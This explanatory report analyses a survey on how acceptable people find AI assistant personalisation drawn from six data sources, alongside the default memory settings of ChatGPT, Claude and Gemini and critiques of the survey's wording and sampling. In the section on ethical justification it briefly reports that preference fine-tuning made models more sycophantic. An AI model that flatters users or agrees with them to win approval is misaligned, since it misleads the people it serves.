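# Public acceptability of AI assistant personalisation, by source of user data

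## Personalised assistants and the data they can use

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that use large language models to generate text in reply to a user's request. Without information about the user, an assistant gives two people who type the same question much the same answer. Personalisation means automatically adapting an assistant's answers to one user, using information about that user beyond the current request. Someone who types "I'm vegetarian, what should I cook tonight?" gets a meatless recipe without any personalisation. The answer is personalised if the same person types only "what should I cook tonight?" and gets a meatless recipe because the system has stored a note about their diet.

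Personalised assistants can use data from very different sources, and people do not feel the same about all of them. The most direct comparison is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of Texas at Austin and the UK AI Security Institute. In September 2025, the researchers asked 530 people to judge six sources: users' written instructions, users' ratings of answers, demographic details, past chats, psychological characteristics and bodily reactions.

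### One request, six sources

If a user asks "what should I cook tonight?", a model with no information about them will probably name a few popular dishes, perhaps pasta, a stir-fry and a roast chicken, and offer to narrow them down.

Users can type standing instructions into a settings page, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The software stores the instruction and adds it to the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation that tells it how to behave or whom it is addressing. Kirk and colleagues call this source of data "stated preferences", but in social science that term covers whatever people say they want, as opposed to revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. In that sense, every opinion in the PRISM-X attitude survey is a stated preference, including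 the opinions about cameras and chat logs. This report calls the source "written instructions" to avoid confusion.

Users can express preferences without words by scoring or ranking answers. The system records the question, the answers offered and the one the user preferred. If a user keeps choosing one short recipe over a list of ten ideas, the system can adapt to make single recipes more likely. It will suggest meatless dishes more often only if the user has rated them well.

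Demographic details work more indirectly. Kirk and colleagues published the record of one participant: male, aged 55 to 64, retired, vocational education, never married, a native English speaker. Their software copied lists like this into the system prompt. The list doesn't mention food, but a model might guess from it that the man lives alone and suggest a dish for one. This helps if the guess is right but irritates him if he is cooking for a partner and four guests.

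Past chats can hold better evidence. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The same remark could lead an assistant to suggest green curry tonight. Remarks also go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how ChatGPT builds up its memories, includes a request for takeaway that is still open tonight. Using a stale note about a trip, ChatGPT lists all-night places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning, but with a current note it lists restaurants near the user's home in California.

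For PRISM-X participants, the term "psychological characteristics" covered mood, personality traits and mental health. A user can report these in a questionnaire, or a system can infer them from the user's writing. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire in a five-day Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice with 992 people. For one group, a language model turned survey answers into plain descriptions, so that a score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges", and the researchers put the resulting portrait in the system prompt. If a user asked what to cook for dinner, the same description could lead an assistant to suggest an unfamiliar technique, and a note about low mood could lead it to suggest something warm and quick.

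An assistant needs a sensor to detect bodily reactions. Kirk and colleagues described a model that tracks facial expressions or eye movements through a camera. Software would first have to turn the video into something a language model can use, such as the label "tired" or a record that the user's eyes rested longest on the second recipe. The assistant might then suggest a fifteen-minute meal, although the user had typed nothing about being tired and might disagree that they were.

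### Two technical routes

The simpler way to personalise is to add text. Software gathers notes about the user, puts them in the system prompt and sends it to the same model everyone else uses. In PRISM-X, the demographic version of this prompt averaged 175 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), and a fuller version averaged 581. To produce the fuller version, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a short portrait of each person from their demographics, self-written preferences, past conversations and record of chosen and rejected answers. The retired man's portrait describes him as favouring informative, concise and neutral replies. Akbulut and colleagues built memory in a similar way. At the end of each day, a model rewrote a running summary of the participant's conversations, which was included in the next day's system prompt.

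The other way is training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In preference fine-tuning, developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust the weights to make the answer a person preferred more likely. If they pool everyone's choices, all users get the same altered model, which may be better but is not adapted to any one of them.

To adapt the model to individuals, Kirk and colleagues also trained a code for each user. The code is a block of numbers that takes up the space of 10 tokens and goes in front of the user's request. Each code is a weighted mixture of ten blocks that all users share, written as e_i = V · w_i, where e_i is the code for user i, V holds the shared blocks and w_i holds that user's weights. They trained V and w_i together, along with changes to the model. Two people with similar tastes in answers should therefore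 end up with similar mixtures. A new user without ratings gets a generic code.

Akbulut and colleagues use a narrower definition of personalisation that excludes this second route. Under their definition, the model uses the individual's information only when it answers, not during training. The wider definition suits the question of acceptability better, because people have opinions about a system that learns from their ratings whether or not engineers call it personalisation.

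Data from the same source can be used to personalise an assistant in different ways. Ratings, for example, can shape the model's weights or be given to the model as a sentence such as "prefers short answers". The choice affects how much control users have. A user can read the word "vegetarian" in a list of notes and delete it, but a learned code contains no words, so correcting it would mean supplying more ratings and seeing whether the answers changed.

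### What the main assistants use

Kirk and colleagues observe that commercial assistants typically take the text route, and by late 2026 the text can come from much more than the user's instructions. OpenAI's October 2026 help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (OpenAI's name for written instructions), stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Memory is the material that accumulates across conversations.

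Google's Gemini has both, and in January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects the assistant to a person's other Google services. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes asking Gemini about tyres for a family minivan and getting a suggestion that took account of road trips recorded in Google Photos. In March 2026, Google listed Photos, Gmail, Calendar, Drive, YouTube history and saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping as sources the feature could use. It was then open only to adults in the United States with a paid plan.

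Whether a feature is on by default depends on the source of the data, and sometimes on the country. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) gives the default settings for its assistant. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* gives them for British users, and Google made the same choice in Canada. The Decoder (2025) and Neowin reported ChatGPT's regional settings when OpenAI extended its use of past chats to free accounts in June 2025.

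| Feature | Source of data | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions (ChatGPT), saved instructions (Gemini) | Text the user writes | Empty until the user writes something |
| ChatGPT, use of past chats | Chat history | On for free accounts in most countries; users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland had to turn it on (June 2025) |
| Claude, memory | Chat history | On for Free, Pro and Max plans; off for individual Team and Enterprise users |
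| Claude, sensitive topics in memory | Health, religion, politics and similar matters in chats | Off |
| Gemini, memory | Chat history | On in the UK and Canada |
| Gemini, Personal Intelligence | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Search and other Google services | Off until the user connects an app; after that, on in each new chat |

Chat history is therefore the source people are most likely to encounter without having asked for it. PRISM-X treated chat history, psychological characteristics and bodily reactions as hypothetical alternatives to the methods in its own experiment, though many participants may already have had some form of personalisation from chat history on their phones.

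The companies are more cautious with some subjects than others. Anthropic says that, by default, Claude does not store information about a user's health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. A user with diabetes who wants suitable recipes may have to mention the condition each time or change the setting. Woodward writes that Gemini is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about health, though it will discuss the subject if asked. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can remember sensitive information they share.

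Neither OpenAI's list of memory sources nor Google's list of services for Personal Intelligence includes wearable devices, although OpenAI's list is open-ended and gives Gmail only as an example of a connected app. For interpreting the survey, it matters more that assistants can now use emails, photographs and search histories for personalisation, since none of these is among the six sources that PRISM-X participants judged. They resemble chat history in volume and in how little effort they require from the user. But people wrote those emails and took those photographs for other purposes, so applying the score for chat history to them would be a guess.

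Users can switch personalisation off for a single conversation. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat can run without memory or custom instructions. Gemini has a similar switch. Permanently removing a fact takes more steps. Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete old chats, and deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved from it. To remove information that came from a connected app, Gemini users have to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app.

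### What acceptability means

Acceptability is how favourably people judge a practice when asked about it. PRISM-X scores it from 0 to 100 for each source of user data. Participants used sliders to show how far they agreed that using the source would make the AI more useful to them, that it would let them keep control, and that they would feel comfortable with it. Kirk and colleagues averaged the three answers. Written instructions scored highest and bodily reactions lowest.

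That number does not measure use. Someone whose assistant draws on past chats may never have opened the settings page, so a large number of users is weak evidence of approval. Many people may also like the idea of written instructions but never write any. Even when people choose actively, their behaviour can differ from their judgements. PRISM-X participants talked to four models side by side, and the model they favoured in explicit judgements matched the one they spoke to first, or wrote to most, only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time. Those figures concern models, not data sources, but they are a reason to measure opinion and behaviour separately.

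Legal consent is permission from a particular person for a particular use of data. A Londoner who saw ChatGPT's prompt about past chats could have disliked the idea but agreed anyway, for the convenience or to dismiss the prompt. A company also cannot treat a high average rating in a survey as permission from customers who never took part. European data protection law recognises grounds other than consent for handling personal data, so a practice can be lawful even if nobody agreed to it or approved of it.

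It is even harder to tell from a survey whether a practice is ethically justified, because a popular practice can still be wrong. In PRISM-X, each extra point on a ten-point scale of sycophancy (excessive agreement and unwarranted praise) was associated with a preference rating about 2 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for the length and other traits of the answers. Fine-tuning on people's preferences made the models more sycophantic, and Kirk and colleagues worry about how that affects users over time. People can also approve of a practice that may harm others. For example, an assistant with access to someone's inbox may process messages from friends who had no say in the matter.

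People can also dislike a harmless practice. For example, a kitchen tablet might use its camera to detect when the cook is squinting, enlarge the recipe and keep no recording. Many people might give this a low acceptability score even though it would hurt nobody.

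## The survey that compared six sources of user data

Kirk and colleagues asked about acceptability at the end of a longer experiment. Participants had just chatted with four AI models without knowing which ones had information about the user. Every participant judged all six sources, so differences in acceptability between sources cannot come from different people judging each one.

### The participants and the trial

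The 530 participants were about a third of the 1,500 people who had taken part in PRISM, a 2023 study in which people rated answers from language models and described in their own words how an AI should behave. They returned two years later through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and were paid £12 an hour.

The returning participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Nearly half lived in the United Kingdom (24.0 per cent) or the United States (22.6 per cent). South Africa, Chile and New Zealand came next, with 6 to 8 per cent each. One participant lived in Japan and none in India or China. Half were women, and only 8 per cent were 65 or older. About 60 per cent had a university degree, and a similar share were native English speakers.

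The respondents knew the technology much better than they had in 2023. Between then and September 2025, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4 to 2.1 per cent. Half now described themselves as "very familiar" with such models.

Before the survey, each participant completed four rounds of conversation with four AI models. One round could be about anything, and the others were about emotional wellbeing, the participant's values and a controversial subject. In each round, the participant sent an opening message to all four models, picked a favourite answer and then had two minutes to continue chatting with any or all of them. At the end of each round, they ranked and rated the models and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

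One of the four models was generic. The researchers fine-tuned another on the pooled choices of PRISM participants, and a third on the same choices with an added code for each user. The fourth received a description of the participant in its system prompt. In the closing questionnaire, 71 per cent of participants agreed that they had been able to tell the models apart, which measures their confidence and doesn't show that they knew what data each model had used.

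### Six descriptions and three questions

The closing questionnaire included a short description of each source. The table paraphrases these descriptions and shows which sources the researchers classed as active or passive. Active sources need explicit input from the user, while passive sources let a system learn without such input.

| Source | What participants read, in brief | Group | Place in the experiment |
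|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model learns from what you wrote, in plain language, about how it should behave | Active | Used |
| Ratings | The model learns from how you scored or ranked its answers, as you did in this study | Active | Used |
| Demographics | The model receives basic details, such as your age, gender or education, and adapts to them | Passive | Used |
| Chat history | The model can see all your earlier conversations and learns implicitly from your replies | Passive | Hypothetical |
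| Psychological characteristics | The model learns your mood, personality traits or mental health and adapts to them | Passive | Hypothetical |
| Physiological signals | The model uses a camera to track and learn from reactions such as facial expressions or eye movements | Passive | Hypothetical |

"Used" means that at least one of the four models drew on the source. The individual codes came from ratings that participants had given in 2023. The prompted model always had the participant's demographic details, and its longer version added their written instructions and the portrait by GPT-4o. That portrait drew partly on 2023 conversations, so chat history was hypothetical only in the fuller form described in the survey, where the model had access to everything. Psychological characteristics and physiological signals were further removed from the experiment. No participant's camera was on,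 and participants had to imagine what an assistant would do with a record of their eye movements.

The three statements behind the acceptability score, each with a slider from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (100), were:

- **Usefulness:** "I think using [METHOD] would make the AI more useful for me."
- **Autonomy:** using the source "still lets me keep control and preserve my autonomy" over how the AI personalises its answers.
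- **Comfort:** "I would feel comfortable with the AI using [METHOD]" to personalise its answers.

The name of the source replaced the word in brackets. All three statements were favourable, so a higher number always meant a more favourable judgement. Someone who gave chat history 80 for usefulness, 45 for autonomy and 55 for comfort would have an acceptability score of 60 for that source.

Kirk and colleagues combined the answers on usefulness, autonomy and comfort because they were closely related. When they averaged each participant's answers across the six sources, the correlations among the three ranged from 0.80 to 0.85. People who generally expected personalisation to be useful also tended to be comfortable with it. But a correlation measures whether people who score higher than others on one question also do so on another, so it can be high even if almost everyone rates a particular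 source lower on one question. The combined score is a reasonable summary, but the separate answers are still worth examining.

### From slider positions to averages

Each person used sliders to respond to three statements about each of six data sources, giving 18 answers. The survey collected 9,531 of a possible 9,540 answers, so very few were skipped. Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people like almost any form of personalisation and push most sliders to the right, while others are wary of all of it.

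To allow for this, Kirk and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression that takes account of several answers coming from the same person. In a slightly simplified notation, it is:

Y_ijk = β_0 + β_j + u_i + ε_ijk

Here Y_ijk is the score that participant i gave to source j on question k. The intercept, β_0, is the average score for written instructions, which the researchers chose as the baseline. The coefficient β_j is the difference between the average score for source j and that baseline, so it is zero for written instructions. The term u_i is how much higher or lower participant i tends to score everything than the average participant does, and ε_ijk is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

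*How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (Schad, Vasishth and colleagues, 2018) explains this way of comparing conditions using two groups whose average response times are 0.8 and 0.4 seconds. If the first group is the baseline, the intercept is 0.8 and the coefficient for the second group is −0.4. If the second group is the baseline, the intercept is 0.4 and the coefficient for the first is +0.4. The choice of baseline changes the numbers in the regression table but not the two averages.

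In PRISM-X, the intercept is 75.75 and the coefficient for chat history is −11.80. The average acceptability of chat history is therefore:

75.75 − 11.80 = 63.95

The same sum gives the averages for the other sources.

| Source | Difference from written instructions | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | baseline | 75.8 |
| Ratings | −2.94 | 72.8 |
| Chat history | −11.80 | 64.0 |
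| Demographics | −15.02 | 60.7 |
| Psychological characteristics | −26.04 | 49.7 |
| Physiological signals | −39.93 | 35.8 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval around each difference is about 1.5 points either way. For chat history, the interval runs from 10.35 to 13.26 points. Even the small gap of 2.94 points between written instructions and ratings is larger than this margin.

The published coefficients compare each source only with written instructions, so they don't directly test whether chat history scored higher than demographics. Almost everyone answered about every source, so the margin of error for that comparison should also be roughly 1.5 points. The gap is 3.2 points, which puts chat history slightly ahead. The model allows for differences in people's general enthusiasm, but not in how much they mind a particular source, such as cameras. The margin would probably be wider if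 it allowed for both.

Those general differences are large enough that a favourable participant may find physiological signals almost as acceptable as an unfavourable participant finds written instructions. Their estimated standard deviation, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average, is 18.7 points. The expected score for physiological signals is 54.5 for a participant one standard deviation more favourable than average, while the expected score for written instructions is 57.0 for a participant one standard deviation less favourable than average.

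Differences between the sources account for 19 per cent of the variation in scores. Together with differences in people's general enthusiasm, they account for 55 per cent. The rest includes differences between the three questions, individual tastes for particular sources and imprecision in where people left the slider.

The average for psychological characteristics was near 50, which could mean that most respondents left the slider near the middle, or that half liked the idea and half hated it. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to offer a mood-aware assistant, because an optional feature might suit a divided public well.

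### Usefulness, autonomy and comfort

Kirk and colleagues also fitted the model separately to the answers about usefulness, autonomy and comfort. Adding each coefficient to its baseline gives these averages:

| Source | Usefulness | Autonomy | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.9 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
| Ratings | 73.7 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| Chat history | 71.3 | 58.3 | 62.3 |
| Demographics | 63.9 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
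| Psychological characteristics | 55.7 | 46.6 | 46.9 |
| Physiological signals | 41.5 | 33.9 | 32.1 |

The order is the same in all three columns, but some of the gaps are too small to matter. Participants were about as comfortable with ratings as with written instructions, with a difference of 1.6 points and a confidence interval that includes zero. Chat history and demographics were level on autonomy.

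Chat history had the most uneven scores. Participants expected it to be nearly as useful as ratings (71 against 74) but gave it only 58 for autonomy. Its slight overall lead over demographics came mainly from usefulness, where it scored 7 points higher.

The researchers added interactions to the model to separate this drop from a general tendency to give lower marks for autonomy. An interaction measures how much the gap between two sources changes from one question to another. Written instructions scored 3.3 points lower on autonomy than on usefulness. Chat history lost a further 9.7 points, the largest extra loss on autonomy for any source. It also lost an extra 8.8 points on comfort.

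This may be because people can see what they have put into a written instruction but can't easily tell what an assistant has taken from years of chats. Suppose someone asked about migraines in March, helped a friend with a divorce in June and planned a holiday in August. If the assistant became unusually gentle in September, any of those conversations might be the cause, and the user wouldn't know which one to delete. This is a guess, because participants didn't explain their scores. Some may instead have disliked the thought of a system reading everything they had ever typed.

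Psychological characteristics scored 56 on usefulness and 47 on both autonomy and comfort. On average, participants leaned slightly towards thinking an assistant would be more useful if it knew their mood or personality, but were slightly uncomfortable with it knowing. Kirk and colleagues single out this source as an example of people seeing a benefit but feeling uneasy. The scores fit that description, although 56 is a weak endorsement. Many participants may have doubted that an assistant would do anything worthwhile with the information.

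Doubts about usefulness matter even more for physiological signals, which scored 35.8. Comfort was the lowest of the three ratings, at 32, but usefulness was only 41. Physiological signals were rated 45 points below written instructions for comfort and 35 points below them for usefulness. Participants apparently saw little point in an assistant watching their faces, as well as finding the idea unpleasant. The two judgements may also have influenced each other, because people who strongly dislike a proposal are unlikely to be generous about its benefits.

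Ratings for demographics fell less between questions. They were about 6 points lower for autonomy than for usefulness, and about 4 points lower for comfort. After correction for the number of tests, neither drop was significantly larger than the corresponding drop for written instructions. Participants seem to have considered their age and education only moderately useful to an assistant, but to have had little additional concern about control or comfort.

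### Active and passive sources

Kirk and colleagues' main conclusion is that people find active personalisation more acceptable than passive personalisation. Acceptability averaged 74.2 for written instructions and ratings, and 52.5 for the other four sources. The regression estimate of the difference is 21.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20.8 to 22.7.

The gap varies with the question:

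| Group | Usefulness | Autonomy | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 75.3 | 71.6 | 75.9 |
| Passive | 58.1 | 49.2 | 50.4 |
| Difference | 17.2 | 22.4 | 25.5 |

Compared with active sources, passive sources lost 5.2 more points on autonomy, and 8.3 more on comfort, than they did on usefulness. Both interactions were statistically significant. Active sources, where the user deliberately supplies the data, scored about as well on comfort as on usefulness. With passive sources, people seem to feel less comfortable than the benefit they expect would suggest.

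The passive average combines scores ranging from 64.0 for chat history to 35.8 for physiological signals. A regression using only the active/passive distinction accounts for 11 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 19 per cent for one that distinguishes all six sources. The grouping captures a real difference, but it does not help a developer choose between chat history and a camera, which are both passive. It also does not isolate the effect of asking for explicit input, because the active sources are also less intimate than a mental-health profile or a video of someone's face.

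Kirk and colleagues describe chat history as a middle ground that people find useful but mark down on autonomy. This is probably the survey's most practical result, given how many assistants now use chat history by default. It suggests that clearer controls might do more to make chat history acceptable than improving what the assistant remembers. The survey can't confirm this, because participants judged only one description of chat history and didn't compare versions with and without good controls.

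The researchers also note that the model with individual codes, which did well in their blind trial, had learned from ratings, one of the two most acceptable sources. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such a system, but participants judged where the data came from, and the description of ratings didn't mention individual codes or changes to a model's weights. Someone who is happy for an assistant to learn from their ratings might feel differently about a code they can't read or edit.

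The match is also less exact for the prompted model. It always used demographics, which scored 60.7 for acceptability, and one version also used written instructions, the most acceptable source. No single survey score applies to that combination. A user might welcome an assistant that follows their instructions but object when it adjusts its answers to their age.

Participants had more experience with some sources than with others. They had rated answers minutes earlier, and all of them had written instructions for an AI in 2023. For the hypothetical sources, they had only the description and what they knew from other products. The three sources used in the experiment averaged 69.8 and the three hypothetical ones 49.8, so unfamiliarity may have contributed to the low scores. Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole ranking, because full access to chat history, which was only described to participants,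 scored higher than demographics, which the experiment had used.

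## How wording, grouping and sampling affect the results

The six descriptions in PRISM-X differ in wording as well as in the kind of data. Participants read that an AI model "receives and adapts to" demographic information, "has access to" all previous conversations, and "tracks and learns from" physical reactions "using a camera". Someone who gave the last description a low score may have objected to an assistant reacting to their face, to a camera being on, or to the word "tracks", which sounds like surveillance. The survey did not ask about users typing their reactions, such as "I'm squinting at this recipe", which would give an assistant much the same information without a camera.

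The description of psychological characteristics groups mood, personality traits and mental health together. Many people might let an assistant notice that they are in a good mood but not that they are depressed, but participants had to rate both with the same slider. The wording also leaves unclear how the model gets this information, so one participant could picture a questionnaire and another could picture the model inferring it from their chats.

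Written instructions got the most favourable wording. The description refers to instructions "you wrote" about how "you wanted it to behave", so participants read something close to an answer to the autonomy question before they reached it. At the end of the same session, they also reread their own instructions from 2023 and could edit them. People do control the text of their written instructions, so the high score may be fair, but the other sources had no similar advantage.

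All six descriptions omit who holds the data, how long they keep it and whether they use it for anything besides personalisation. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) found that such details can matter a great deal. In the study, 18 regular ChatGPT users were shown a total of 215 personal conclusions that software had drawn from their own chat histories. On a scale from 1 to 5, their comfort with the same conclusions averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used them to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used them to target ads, and 2.34 if outside tools used them when acting for the user. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, those averages are about 69, 40 and 34.

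*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this, because who received the data made no detectable difference in its survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. But all its scenarios involved sharing conversations with an organisation such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company. In the figures from Monteiro and colleagues, the large drop is between the platform and everyone else, while advertisers and outside tools are close together. Both results would make sense if people mainly mind their data leaving the service where they typed it. If so, PRISM-X participants who pictured their chats staying with the assistant's maker were judging a different proposal from those who pictured them going to a data broker.

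Survey questions can easily name who would receive the data. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), researchers asked people how comfortable they would be sharing their calendar, contacts, photos and location with a social media company, and showed them a typical Android permission pop-up to make the question concrete.

### Regrouping the six sources

Kirk and colleagues class demographics as passive, which is debatable, because participants had typed in those details themselves for the original PRISM study. The averages from the regression show what happens if demographics change sides:

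(75.75 + 72.81 + 60.73) / 3 − (63.95 + 49.71 + 35.82) / 3 ≈ 19.9

The gap shrinks by less than 2 points. Leaving out physiological signals, by far the lowest-scoring source, has a bigger effect.

| Grouping | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Written instructions and ratings against the other four (as published) | 21.7 |
| Demographics moved to the active group | 19.9 |
| Physiological signals left out | 16.2 |
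| Both changes | 12.9 |
| Psychological characteristics and physiological signals against the other four | 25.5 |

Active sources lead in the first four rows, but by margins that vary from 13 to 22 points. The published figure is therefore a poor measure of how much people value being asked in general, and it depends heavily on whether a camera is included.

The last row groups the sources by intimacy instead, which separates the scores more sharply than the published grouping does. This weakens the active/passive explanation. The survey can't show which explanation is better, because none of its descriptions had a user volunteering something intimate, such as telling an assistant about their depression so that it would adapt.

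Six descriptions is also a very small sample. The published 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap, 20.8 to 22.7 points, accounts for how answers might vary with a different 530 people, but not with a different six descriptions. Even if being active had no bearing on acceptability, the two active sources would take the top two places by chance one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to pick two sources out of six.

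A crude calculation treats the six averages as the only data, with two in one group and four in the other. It gives the same gap of 21.7 points, but with a 95 per cent interval from about −5 to 48. The exact limits are unreliable because the calculation assumes that scores vary equally within both groups, which they plainly don't. Researchers would need more descriptions to narrow this interval much, since recruiting thousands more participants would mainly narrow the published one.

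### Threats to the average scores

A bias that moves all six scores by the same amount changes the averages but not the order. Such a bias could arise because all three statements were favourable, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Suppose someone's considered view of a source is 60 and this habit adds 8, so they answer 68. If they were asked instead whether they would feel uneasy, their considered answer would be 40 and the habit would raise it to 48, which becomes 52 when the scale is reversed. The average of 68 and 52 is 60, so mixing favourable and unfavourable statements cancels the habit. Without that mixture, the habit would make every source in PRISM-X look more acceptable than it is.

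Answering habits may also partly explain why ratings of usefulness, autonomy and comfort are highly correlated, since someone who favours the right-hand end of the slider would score high on all three. Stable differences between people account for 45 per cent of the variation left after removing differences between sources. Some of this reflects real enthusiasm and some may reflect how people use the slider, but a single session can't separate the two. The three questions therefore probably don't provide three independent pieces of evidence.

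The sample could also push the averages up. People who join a paid research panel such as Prolific have already agreed to give strangers information about themselves for money, so they are probably more relaxed about personal data than the general public. The original PRISM samples of 300 people in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, while in other countries the researchers only tried to balance gender.

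Official surveys do more to include people who don't answer surveys online. DSIT, the British government's technology department, offers a paper version of its public engagement survey for people who can't or would rather not answer online. Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI* describes a survey in which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, interviewed 4,000 members of the public and another 200 adults with little or no access to digital services.

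About half of the PRISM participants born in South Africa (47 of 91) and Chile (32 of 63) returned for PRISM-X, compared with about a third of those born in the United States (109 of 338). Those who returned may be keener on AI than the rest, since they volunteered for a second long session with it. If the 970 people who did not return would have scored chat history 10 points lower than the returners did, the average for all 1,500 would be 57.5 instead of 64.0.

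The average score for a source also doesn't show how many people object to it. Chat history could average 64 even if 72 per cent of its scores were just below the midpoint of 50 and the rest were 100. A more realistic estimate uses the regression, in which individual answers have a standard deviation of about 28 points around the average for their source. If these followed a bell curve, about 18 per cent of the answers on written instructions would fall below 50, compared with 31 per cent for chat history and 69 per cent for physiological signals.

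Slider answers rarely follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide. A direct count from the data Kirk and colleagues released would be better. Still, if around three in ten answers about chat history were unfavourable, that would be a large minority for a feature that is often on by default.

### Threats to the order

A bias can change the order of the sources only if it affects some more than others. The wording about the camera is an obvious candidate, but it would have to have lowered the acceptability of physiological signals by 14 points for a more neutral description to move them above psychological characteristics, and by 40 points for them to match written instructions.

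The statistical model is a smaller worry. Because it makes no allowance for people's tastes for particular sources, its margins of error are too narrow. In the worst case, those tastes account for all the leftover variation, and a person's three answers about a source count as only one. If those tastes vary about equally for every source, the margin for the difference between two sources is:

1.96 × √(2 × 435.87 / 530) ≈ 2.5 points

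Here 435.87 is the regression's residual variance and 530 is the number of participants. The published margin is about 1.5. Even with a margin of 2.5, the leads of written instructions over ratings (2.9 points) and of chat history over demographics (3.2 points) exceed the margin, but only slightly.

If the people who didn't return preferred demographics to chat history by more than 1.8 points on average, the two sources would swap places among the original 1,500. To close the gap between active and passive sources, they would have to prefer passive sources by almost 12 points, which is hard to believe.

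Tiredness may have made the differences look smaller than they are. Sessions lasted 52 minutes on average, and the sliders came near the end. A participant who sets all 18 sliders to roughly the same value pulls the average difference between sources towards zero. If one in ten did that, the gap between active and passive sources among the other participants would be about 24 points.

The broad ranking, with written instructions and ratings the most acceptable and physiological signals the least, is therefore much more reliable than any single score.

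### Asking about the service or the data

The PRISM-X questions ask about a source of data and mention only a general benefit, that the AI would be "more useful for me". Questions that ask about a personalised service tend to get more favourable answers. In 2019, between 77 and 88 per cent of people in representative online samples from Germany, Great Britain and the United States accepted personalised film or music recommendations. In the same samples, 53 to 63 per cent objected to websites recording and using their browsing and search history. Between 64 and 75 per cent rated personalised services, on average, as more acceptable than either the use of personal information or the collection of data about their online activity.

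The two sets of questions in that comparison differed in more than one way. Those about personal information concerned its use for personalised advertising, while those about services included entertainment, shopping and search results. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of advertising.

A later experiment varied the framing at random. In *Does Reluctance to Share Personal Data Reduce Citizen Demand for Personalized Services?*, Aguirre, Roseth and Santamaria (2024) described two imaginary public services, a scholarship and a health check, to 2,813 people on Inter-American Development Bank mailing lists, mostly about digital government. One group read about the benefits, a second read about the benefits and that the government would need personal data, and a third read only about the data.

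For both services, mentioning the data reduced the share of people interested by about 3 percentage points. Among people told about the data, describing the benefits as well raised the share by 5.0 points for the scholarship and 6.1 for the health check. The share was 7.8 points higher for the scholarship and 8.9 for the health check when people were told only about the benefits than when they were told only about the data.

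These effects are modest. Between 85 and 95 per cent of respondents were interested whatever they read, so mentioning a benefit could not raise the figure much. Only 5.1 per cent of the people who received the invitation completed the survey, and subscribers to a development bank's mailing lists may favour digital government more than most people do. Interest in a free health check is also different from comfort with an assistant that reads old chats.

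The experiment suggests that mentioning a concrete benefit would have raised the PRISM-X scores, perhaps most for sources whose benefits are hard to picture. Most people can imagine why an assistant should remember their diet, but they may need an example to see the point of eye tracking, such as an assistant that enlarges the text when someone struggles to read it. Adding that example would probably narrow the gap between eye tracking and written instructions, but an effect of the size that Aguirre and colleagues measured would be far too small to close it. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Aguirre and colleagues measured the share of people who were interested, while PRISM-X recorded positions on a slider.

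### Separating the kind of data from how the assistant got it

A vignette experiment can separate the features that the PRISM-X descriptions combine. Researchers write a short scenario with several blanks, fill the blanks at random for each reader and ask people to rate the result. A difference in average ratings must then come from the changed words or from luck, and luck is unlikely to explain it if the sample is large enough.

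Tran and colleagues built scenarios from a template with seven blanks. In one possible scenario, a hospital in the European Union receives a person's ChatGPT conversations to study the risks of AI to society. The seven recipients, three locations and eight purposes alone make 168 combinations, and the scenarios also varied in consent, anonymity and the content of the chats. These were too many for one person to rate, so each participant rated 30 random scenarios for how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them. With 9,000 ratings on each question, the researchers could compare hospitals with insurers while averaging over the other factors.

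Smaller designs are easier to control. *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025), a study of software that rewrites text to protect privacy, crossed two scenarios with three levels of sensitivity and three reasons for collecting the data. This produced 18 vignettes for each technical method and 72 in total. In *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, Gerdon (2024) varied the type of data, the organisation involved and the conditions of use, and ran the survey in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom at two points in time. Repeating the same scenarios shows whether an effect is limited to one country or one year.

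When a one-paragraph scenario has seven changing details, readers may skim past some of them, so a detail with no measured effect could be one that people didn't notice. Combining details at random can also produce odd scenarios, which people may not take seriously.

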